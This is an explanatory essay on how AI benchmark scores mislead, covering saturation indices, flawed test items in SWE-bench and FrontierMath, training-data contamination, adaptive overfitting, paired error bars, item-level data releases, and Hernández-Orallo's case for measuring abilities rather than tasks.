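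Astra can score almost perfectly on Tier 4 without having mastered research mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor made of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought significant and difficult. A system has a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

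Part of this gap comes from the format, because a proof that mathematicians would accept may need an enormous amount of extra work in Lean. One earlier AI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. More money also helped. Over further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved five problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000, but no attempt solved any of the other 63.

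The Erdős results also show how the saturation index can mislead. The best of the five models scored 3% and the fifth scored 0%, which gives an index of 0.78 with the default setting. That is almost the same as for the example test on which the top systems scored 95% and 92%. The index therefore hardly distinguishes a nearly solved test from one on which models have just begun to make progress.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 can still tell systems apart depends on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and carries out its actions. The benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness,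 which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

OpenAI quotes only the 99.9% and says that Astra saturates the benchmark. With the Standard harness, Astra's score is still well below the maximum. Even the higher score shows only that one system has reached the ceiling. If its rivals are far behind, ARC-AGI-3 can still separate them from Astra and from each other, though it can no longer distinguish a better system from Astra. The same caution applies to Tier 4. ARC Prize also reports that on 96% of levels Astra used fewer actions than the median person it tested, but this compares Astra with people and doesn't settle whether the benchmark is saturated.

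Humanity's Last Exam has held up better by Akhtar and colleagues' measure. Its index is low because its top five scores have a wide spread of 11.4 points. That snapshot predates Astra, so it describes the first half of 2026 at the latest.

### Plateaus caused by faulty items

If some of the items on a test are faulty, scores can level off well below 100% even though systems are still improving. The faulty items matter little while a benchmark is hard, but they cause most of the remaining failures as scores approach their limit. For example, if the answer key is wrong for 15 of a test's 100 items, correct answers to those items score nothing. The faulty items then make up fewer than a fifth of the 80 items failed by a system that scores 20%, but 15 of the 20 failed by a system that scores 80%.

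Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, collected bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes the projects' programmers made in response. An AI system gets the report or request and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI knew that some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three engineers and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability.

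OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

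The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One test required a function named get_annotation, although the problem never mentioned that name, so a working solution that called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not mentioned. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

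The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, so it does not mean that most of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. The 82 known to be flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some systems did pass the faulty tests, which makes the plateau harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, but the model's written reasoning included the release in which the project had added it. OpenAI also found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. A model that has seen the original fix can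 guess what an unfair test requires, so contamination raised some scores that faulty tests had lowered. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

The replacement had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each one and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

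The best score is higher than the share of sound tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Systems can pass broken tasks because some faulty tests are too lenient. The engineers judged insufficient testing, which lets an incomplete fix pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. Some systems may also have guessed or remembered what an overly strict test required. A rising score on SWE-bench Pro could therefore reflect better programming or more success at satisfying bad tests, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

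OpenAI makes some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But the audits also reflected poorly on OpenAI, which had curated one benchmark and endorsed the other. The review of SWE-bench Pro probably missed some faults, because engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows that having experts write the problems does not prevent such errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that the statement of another was wrong. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. After people had checked the results, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that 42% of the 350 original problems needed correction (135) or removal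 (12).

These errors cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and found that the share of problems it had solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. All the available models together had solved 57%, and he guessed that even repeated runs of all of them would stay below 70%. He made this estimate before the review. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the same set, so his ceiling may have been partly due to errors in the answer key. Astra could hardly have reached 98% on the original Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems turned out to need correction or removal.

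## What makes a benchmark result scientific evidence

The estimate that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath was at least open to correction, because it specified the models, the problems and an upper limit. Errors in the answer key therefore counted against it. Many claims based on benchmarks are less specific. For example, "B is better at mathematics than A" might mean that B would beat A on other problems of the same kind, or that B's training method generally produces better systems than A's.

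Different claims about machine learning models need different experiments. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, sorts the claims by what the experiment has to vary. To compare two finished systems on one task, an evaluator needs a sample of test items. To compare two training methods, the evaluator also has to train several systems with each, because a network's random starting values and the choice of training examples affect the result. To show that a method works well in general, the evaluator needs a sample of tasks. Williams says that only one of five papers he had reviewed for a leading conference made its comparison properly, though five papers is a small sample.

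A benchmark score is evidence for a claim if the test could have produced a result that counted against the claim and the evaluator has estimated how much the score could vary by chance. Other people must also be able to repeat the test and get a similar result.

### From experiment to habit

In 1988, Bruce Buchanan made a case for AI as an experimental science. Hernández-Orallo connects this view with the growing complexity of AI systems. A researcher can work out how a simple program will behave by reading its code, but has to run a complex one and observe it.

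In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe published questions for anyone designing an AI experiment. They asked how many examples the program could handle, what would count as good performance, and whether there was a standard for comparison. They also asked whether the program was supposed to be general, since a claim of generality needs a wide range of tests. Pat Langley made a similar appeal to machine learning researchers in an editorial that year.

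Reviewers began to insist on testing, but some researchers disliked the result. Drummond claimed in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that the field had ignored most of Langley's advice. A paper now needed many tables of results and a statistical test at the end to get into a major conference. Drummond and Japkowicz called this an addiction in *Warning* (2010). Researchers followed fixed rules for choosing measures, datasets and statistical tests, and readers trusted their conclusions for that reason.

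They objected to each part of the routine. A single number such as accuracy leaves out whatever is hard to measure. Early machine learning researchers cared whether people could understand a system's decisions, for example, but interest in this declined partly because nobody could measure it. Readers also overestimate what statistical tests show. Many take a p-value as the probability that two systems are equally good, but it is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if they were equally good. The standard datasets were not a random sample of real problems, so success on them gave no clear idea of how a method would do elsewhere.

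Drummond and Japkowicz disagreed about the remedy, so they wrote much of the paper as a debate. One side wants better testing, because only careful experiments revealed that clever ideas about how people think have often lost to brute-force statistics. The other wants broader experiments that explore and compare ideas as well as confirm them: "Empirical evidence should lead to explanation, not stand in its stead." Both sides accept that researchers have to test their claims.

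### Why unseen items support a general claim

A score on a held-out test set can support a claim about untested items for the same reason that a poll of a thousand voters can support a claim about an electorate. If the test items are a random draw from a large pool and the system has not seen them, its score estimates its success rate on the whole pool. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability that a score on n items differs from that rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

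If k systems take the same test, the probability that at least one of the scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error that covers all k systems at once:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

On a test of 1,000 items with δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one system, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. The margin grows slowly because k, the number of systems, is inside a logarithm, so a competition can have thousands of entrants and still produce useful scores. Adding items helps more, since quadrupling their number halves the margin.

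ImageNet's validation set, on which most researchers report their results, has 50,000 images. For a margin of one point, the formula covers about 550 systems. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a sharper calculation that uses the systems' average accuracy of 75.6% and covers 257,397 systems at the same margin.

The guarantee covers only items from the same pool, and it holds only if developers settled on all k systems before seeing any test scores.

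### When developers adapt to the test

Developers seldom meet this last condition. They test a system, look at the score, change something and test again. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this repeated testing makes each new system depend on the test items through the earlier scores, so the usual margins of error no longer apply.

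An extreme example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 101 programs that answer at random. Their scores scatter around 50%, some by a point or two. The developer then reverses every answer of the programs that scored below 50% and builds a combined program that gives the majority answer to each question.

The combined program scores about 60% on the test, but it will get only half of any new questions right. With 1,001 programs, it would score about 79% on the test. The developer saw only the total scores, never the answer key. Mania and colleagues give the general rule that the error grows roughly as √(log k / n) when k systems are fixed in advance and tested on n questions, but can reach about √(k/n) when a developer combines systems selectively.

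The same problem exists outside AI. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) compares it to the "garden of the forking paths", Gelman and Loken's name for the many choices open to a scientist analysing data. A scientist who picks promising variables and then tests them on the same data can get a low p-value from pure noise, because the p-value does not account for how the variables were chosen.

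Mania and colleagues describe a technical defence by Dwork and others that adds noise to what developers learn from the test set, which lets them reuse it far more often. Blum and Hardt showed that scores also stay reliable for longer if developers consider only whether a system has beaten the previous best. In the example above, that restriction would hide most of the information the developer needs to decide which programs to reverse.

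### Repeating the test with new items

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new ImageNet test to find out how much adaptation had distorted real scores. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website as the original images and from a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of systems on the new images.

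Every system scored lower on the new images than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The system that scored highest on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Either developers had tuned their systems to the old images, or the new images were harder. These explanations predict different patterns. If tuning caused the drop, later systems should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images.

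They lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A system that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a system that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The gap between them would grow from ten points to about eleven. The ranking of systems hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs. The evidence therefore favours harder images over tuning as the explanation for the lower scores.

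The experiment also shows that error bars can understate the uncertainty in a score. The 95% interval for the top system's original score ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, but a careful attempt to rebuild the same test gave a result more than ten points lower. The interval covers only chance in which images were drawn from the pool, not small differences in how people made the pool, which mattered much more here.

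*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see a public ranking while they work and a separate test, used only once, decides the final ranking. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that systems tend to make similar mistakes. Pairs of ImageNet systems were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Developers who test near-copies of the same system have fewer chances to benefit from luck than developers who test unrelated systems.

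Those results reassured people about systems whose developers had kept the test items out of training. Language models, however, may have been trained on the test items. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

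The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. When people saw one new problem among four old ones, they picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on the old ones in GSM8k, by up to 8%. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral model families did worse, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, as would be expected if they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, and even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than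 half of GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to reason well enough that memorisation did not matter. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of over-fitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

These models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the finding does not rule out contamination in later models. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found contamination in leading models from three companies but did not establish how many points it added to their scores. A new test matched to the original, such as GSM1k, can estimate that effect, but each benchmark needs its own matched test, which works only while its problems stay private.

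Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proposes instead that evaluators train every model on the same practice material for a task just before testing it, so that none is better prepared. This suits comparisons between models, but the training changes them, so the scores no longer describe the products people use.

### How certain a comparison is

Suppose System A scores 80% and System B scores 82% on the same 500 items. The standard errors of the two scores are about 1.8 and 1.7 points. If the samples were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, so the two-point gap would be only about 0.8 standard errors. The 95% interval would run from A being 2.9 points better to B being 6.9 points better, and a test would need about 3,000 items to make a two-point gap convincing.

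But the samples are not independent, because both systems answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them item by item. Hard items tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both, and this shared variation cancels out when the evaluator looks only at the differences. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between the systems' results on individual items, the standard error of the gap becomes

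$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

In practice, the result depends on how many items only one of the systems gets right. In every row of this table, A has 400 correct answers and B has 410:

| Only A correct | Only B correct | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 82 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 34 | 44 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
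| 5 | 15 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The first row is what one would expect if the systems' mistakes were unrelated. In the last row they disagree on only 20 items, and B wins 15 of them. That is fairly good evidence that B is better, even though the published scores are the same in both cases. For right-or-wrong items, Williams describes McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the systems disagree. If a and b are the numbers in the first two columns, the test computes

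$$\frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The first row gives 0.5 and the last gives 4.05.

When a test's questions are related, its results are less precise than the number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a system that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Using real model results, Miller found that accounting for these groups of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages.

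Evaluators can reduce the noise from variation in a model's answers by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Further repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

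All of these formulas assume that the items are a random sample from a larger population of questions. Miller states this assumption, but few benchmark makers choose their items that way. The intervals are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. A score difference within the intervals is weak evidence, and even a larger one may depend on how the benchmark makers chose the questions.

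### Whether a ranking is enough

Some researchers think that benchmarks have served science well despite all this. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the recent speed of AI progress to "frictionless reproducibility". *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023) lists its ingredients as shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, and contrasts it with the unreplicable research that has damaged social psychology. When researchers can rerun a rival's work with almost no effort, they can start from its best result instead of arguing about whether it is real.

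Hardt makes a narrower case. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers put test sets on the internet against the statistical advice to lock them away, and the method worked anyway. He thinks it worked because rankings carry over to new data even when scores do not. The ImageNet replication is one example. In another, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

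As Hardt himself says, this stability does not carry over to language models, which no longer share training data. Averaging over many tasks also makes their rankings less stable. Suppose a leaderboard ranks systems by their average place on three tasks, and system P beats system Q on the first two but loses on the third. P leads with an average place of 1.33 to Q's 1.67. Then two weak systems join, finishing behind both P and Q on the first two tasks but between Q and P on the third. P's average place drops to 2 while Q's stays at 1.67, so Q now leads, although neither system has changed.

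Even a stable ranking doesn't explain why one system beats another. The cause may be a better technique, more training data or a larger computing budget, and a researcher who wants to build on the winning system needs to know which. The reforming side in Drummond and Japkowicz's debate wanted experiments to provide this kind of explanation. Recht and colleagues' work shows that benchmarks can do so when researchers design the test around rival explanations, but few leaderboard entries come from such tests.

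Donoho's claim about progress is also hard to test. Computing power and data grew enormously over the same period, and no comparable field had both but lacked open competitions. The replication results support the narrower claim that competition on a shared test identified better systems in image recognition. Researchers could use the test to choose which design to develop further, but a company could not have relied on it to learn how often the top system would be wrong, since that system's error rate was 17% on the old images and 28% on the new ones.

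### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders usually cannot make a paired comparison, because developers publish total scores and not which items each system got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators routinely release each item, the test conditions, the system's response and that response's score. Every benchmark run already produces this information, but most evaluators discard it. To show that sharing it is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

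Results on individual items can help identify bad ones. For each item, an analyst can calculate the correlation across systems between success on that item and the total score on all the others. A good item has a clearly positive correlation because stronger systems are more likely to get it right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, one item had a correlation of 0.84, but others were near zero or negative. A negative correlation can mean that the answer key is wrong, so stronger systems lose marks for correct answers. It can also mean that the item tests something different from the rest, so a person still has to read it.

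Item-level results can also offer a clue to why systems fail. One task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and then asks what Emily is afraid of. One analysis grouped items that the same models tended to get right or wrong together. Nearly all the items in one group had the answer "wolf", and every item in another had the answer "sheep", a pattern that a total score would have hidden. If the models had differed only in deductive ability, the animal should not have mattered. Some models may have favoured "wolf" because people are commonly afraid of wolves.

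One objection to publishing test items is that it makes contamination worse. The proposal's defense is that developers can filter the items out of their training data only if they know what they are, and that outsiders need the responses to check whether developers have done so. The proposal also allows for holding some items back or releasing the data after a delay. This defense assumes that developers want to filter, and the case for secrecy is strongest when they don't.

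Releasing the mark for each item, but not the questions, would be enough for paired comparisons and for spotting suspicious items. But it would give developers much more to adapt to than a total score does. On a secret test of yes-or-no questions, a developer who recorded the system's answers could work out the whole answer key from a single set of marks. Tests with open-ended answers would reveal less, but developers would still learn exactly which items to work on. Evaluators could delay the marks until they had retired the items, but by then newer systems might have replaced the ones they had tested.

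## Measuring tasks or measuring abilities: Hernández-Orallo's 2017 argument

Even complete item-level results describe only the items on the test. Predicting how a system will handle work that no test includes requires a claim about the system itself, for example that it reasons well or learns quickly. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) asked AI researchers to measure such properties. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, while ability-oriented evaluation measures a property of the system that explains and predicts its performance on many jobs, including new ones.

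The article grew out of a lecture that Hernández-Orallo (2014) gave at a Spanish summer school. *AI Evaluation*, the 2016 paper, is an earlier draft with the same main argument, and he describes it as largely superseded by the journal version. In the journal version's abstract, he also promises to trace how some tests changed over time and to analyse the existing AI tests that come closest to measuring abilities. In *The Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter on AI in his separate 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*, he asks whether harder benchmark tasks demand more intelligence.

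### Two definitions of AI

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". On this definition, an evaluation should measure how intelligent the machines are. Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined it as making machines that can do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" people. On his definition, an evaluation only has to check whether the machines do those tasks well. Hernández-Orallo thinks Minsky's definition describes most AI research better, which is why researchers seldom use anything like an intelligence test.

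Machines proved able to do many of these tasks without being intelligent. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but its designers had given it a great deal of knowledge about chess. Hernández-Orallo thinks it is fair to say that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. He doesn't regard this as a failure. A machine built for one job often does it more predictably than a person would, which partly explains AI's success.

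Progress had been impressive by Minsky's definition. Machines overtook people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at chess in the 1990s and at television quizzes in the 2010s, though no single system could do all three. People disagreed about whether there had been any progress by McCarthy's definition. Some thought machines were more intelligent than fifty years earlier, while others thought only computing power had grown. None of the tests in Hernández-Orallo's survey could settle the dispute.

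Hernández-Orallo concludes that specialised systems need task-oriented evaluation and general systems need ability-oriented evaluation. A Mars rover's navigation program has one job, so engineers can test it on that job. The owner of a household robot or a digital assistant will want it to do things its designers never thought of, so no list of tasks can be complete. For such systems he suggests a third definition of AI, as making machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

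The argument that general systems need ability tests also assumes that machines have abilities stable enough to predict how they will do on new tasks. Psychologists have a century of evidence for this in people, but in 2017 there was very little for machines.

### Three ways to test behaviour

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes three ways of testing a system's behaviour, which he calls human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation.

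In human discrimination, people judge a system or compare it with a person. The best-known example is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene had passed. To pass, it had to fool more than 30% of the judges in five-minute conversations, and it fooled 10 of the 30 (33%), the minimum needed. Hernández-Orallo saw no significant advance on earlier contests, or even on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

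Hernández-Orallo's main objection to the Turing test is that it measures how much a machine resembles a person. An intelligent machine that did not seem human would fail, and a simple one that used the right tricks could pass. The test also needs human judges every time. It works better when resemblance is the goal, as in BotPrize, a contest to build computer-controlled characters that other players of a shooting game mistake for people. Some researchers think that even in this contest, people watching recordings judge better than players, who have to concentrate on surviving in the game.

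Hernández-Orallo's main example of a problem benchmark is the machine learning repository at Irvine. Its weakness is that researchers usually pick 10 or 20 of its datasets and a few rival methods, and can choose both to suit their own method. They also tend to run each method many times on a few datasets, though he points out that 20 datasets with ten runs each give less information than 200 datasets with one run each.

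The reason is that repeated runs reduce only the noise within a dataset. Suppose a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets and 2 points between runs on the same dataset. If the datasets are a random sample, 20 datasets with ten runs each estimate the method's average accuracy with a standard error of 2.2 points. With 200 datasets and one run each, the standard error is 0.7 points. Both designs take 200 runs, but preparing 200 datasets is much more work.

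Peer confrontation, in which systems play matches against each other, gives results that depend on the opponents. If every entrant in a yearly tournament improves by the same amount, the win rates stay the same and the tournament shows no progress. Organisers could re-enter old programs as a fixed comparison, but developers would then learn to beat those particular programs.

Hernández-Orallo particularly liked the General Game Playing competition, which has run since 2005. Entrants receive the rules of a game only when play begins, so their designers can't prepare them for that particular game. But he thought many programs that did well in the competition would be helpless at Atari video games, because it covers only games that its description language can express.

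### Three ways to summarise the results

All of these tests produce a set of results that somebody has to summarise. Hernández-Orallo gives the average from the arithmetic example alongside two alternatives:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

$$\Phi_{min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)], \qquad \Phi_{max}(\pi, M) = \max_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

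As before, π is the system, M the set of problems, p(μ) a problem's weight and 𝔼[R(π, μ)] the system's average result on it. Φ_min is the worst of these results and Φ_max the best. Suppose a system gets these results on three problems:

| Problem | Weight | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67. The worst case is 0.2 and the best case is 0.9. The average suits a user who will meet the problems in about the same proportions as the weights, while a cautious user would look at the worst case. The best case is useful mainly to someone who can choose which problems to give the system. Hernández-Orallo warns that a published average can actually be a best case when researchers choose the problems used to test their own method.

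An average is also meaningful only if the results are on comparable scales. If problem 3 gave up to 10,000 points and the others up to one, the system's result on it would be 2,000 and the average would be 400.63, of which problems 1 and 2 would contribute only 0.63. Converting every result to the same unit, such as the cost of errors in euros, avoids this.

The weights also matter for whether a system can be good in general. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning imply that, under certain distributions over all possible problems, no method does better than any other on average. Hernández-Orallo rejects the conclusion some people have drawn from this, that the search for generally capable methods is futile. The theorems treat a problem and its opposite as equally likely, he argues, while real problems come from a world with regularities. One method can therefore be better than another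 across the problems people face. But a claim that a system is good in general still needs some account of which problems count and how much.

### When designers learn the test

A benchmark can mislead even if no test item gets into the training data, because designers can learn the test and build what they learn into the system. Hernández-Orallo calls the extreme case the "big switch", in which a program identifies the problem it faces and runs a solution its designers prepared for it. A robot that recognised a chess board or a bridge table and started the matching program would play both games well but be useless at a third. In such cases, he says, the benchmark evaluates the researchers and not their system.

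The trick works best when the problems are few and public. Evaluators can make the trick harder to use by keeping the problems secret until the test or by using a program to generate new ones. A generator can alter real examples or build problems from rules. If the rules fix how likely each problem is, they also define the weights in the formula. But generators can produce absurd or unusable problems, and some tasks need real data. For instance, a test of whether a car can detect pedestrians needs many labelled street scenes, which are expensive to collect.

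Nobody can test a system on every item in a large pool. If testers started with the most heavily weighted items, designers would predict the choice and prepare for those items. Random sampling avoids this but may waste many tests on nearly identical items. Hernández-Orallo therefore recommends sampling for diversity by grouping similar items, testing some from every group, and weighting the results by group size.

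Suppose 90% of a pool of 100,000 arithmetic items are additions and 10% are multiplications. A system gets all of the additions and 30% of the multiplications right, so its success rate on the whole pool is 93%. A random sample of 100 items would include about ten multiplications, and the standard error of the score would be about 2.6 points. A sample of 50 additions and 50 multiplications cuts the error to about 0.65 points. The evaluator has to weight the two results by each type's share of the pool, since the plain average of this sample would be 65%. The improvement is large because this system never fails an addition, and it would be smaller if both kinds of item gave mixed results.

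The other option is to sample items by difficulty. A strong system passes every easy item and a weak one fails every hard item, so these results provide little information about either system's ability. An adaptive test gives harder items after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes, until it reaches the level at which the system begins to fail. None of the AI benchmarks that Hernández-Orallo surveyed worked this way.

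Adaptive testing needs a measure of difficulty. Psychologists usually estimate it from how many people fail an item, as in item response theory, a family of statistical models. In his book, Hernández-Orallo develops another approach, deriving difficulty from the problem itself.

### Why abilities are harder to measure

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so researchers have to define it, find exercises that represent it, and infer it from the results.

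Psychologists have organised human abilities into hierarchies such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has many narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as visual processing and short-term memory in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Hernández-Orallo notes that the broad abilities resemble the chapters of an AI textbook. But the theory came from studying people, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses need not group in the same way.

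A benchmark can also be named after an ability without measuring it in the relevant sense. For example, AI researchers hold competitions in planning, which means working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The entrants plan because their designers built them to. They can't recognise that a new problem requires planning and then plan, as a person with the ability could.

An obvious shortcut is to give machines the tests that psychologists give people. After IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged it to take an IQ test. At the lower of the challenge's two levels, programmers could see the types of question beforehand. He thought only a machine that passed the higher level, where they could not, would be truly intelligent.

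Detterman was unaware that a program had already done quite well at something like the lower level. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that recognised certain kinds of IQ question and applied a prepared method to each. It averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, but Sanghi and Dowe said plainly that it wasn't intelligent.

The program's scores varied widely around the average. On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, it scored between 95 and 112.5, and on another test it scored 108. On the remaining three it scored 59, 60 and 84. On the usual IQ scale, about 80% of people would score below 112.5, but more than 99% would score above 59. A person's results would rarely differ so much. One would expect this pattern from a big switch that had methods for the question types on some tests and few for those on others.

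This result does not discredit IQ tests for people. A person who scores 108 is not running a program written for the test, so success on a few types of question is evidence of wider ability. In a machine, the same score may show only that a programmer studied those types of question. Publishers of professional IQ tests keep the questions secret partly because people could also practise on them.

Keeping the questions secret would not solve every problem with giving IQ tests to machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answered Detterman in a 2012 article, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. In the draft, Hernández-Orallo mainly objects that psychologists have studied the link between questions and abilities only in people. Quick reactions go with higher intelligence in humans, for instance, but there is no reason to expect this of machines. Psychologists could also keep replacing questions that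 machines learned to answer with ones they still failed. The test would then track the weaknesses of current technology instead of measuring a fixed ability.

Animal tests use rewards instead of written instructions, which suits AI systems that learn by trial and error. But many, such as tests of memory, are too easy for a computer, and others need a body that can move around in the real world.

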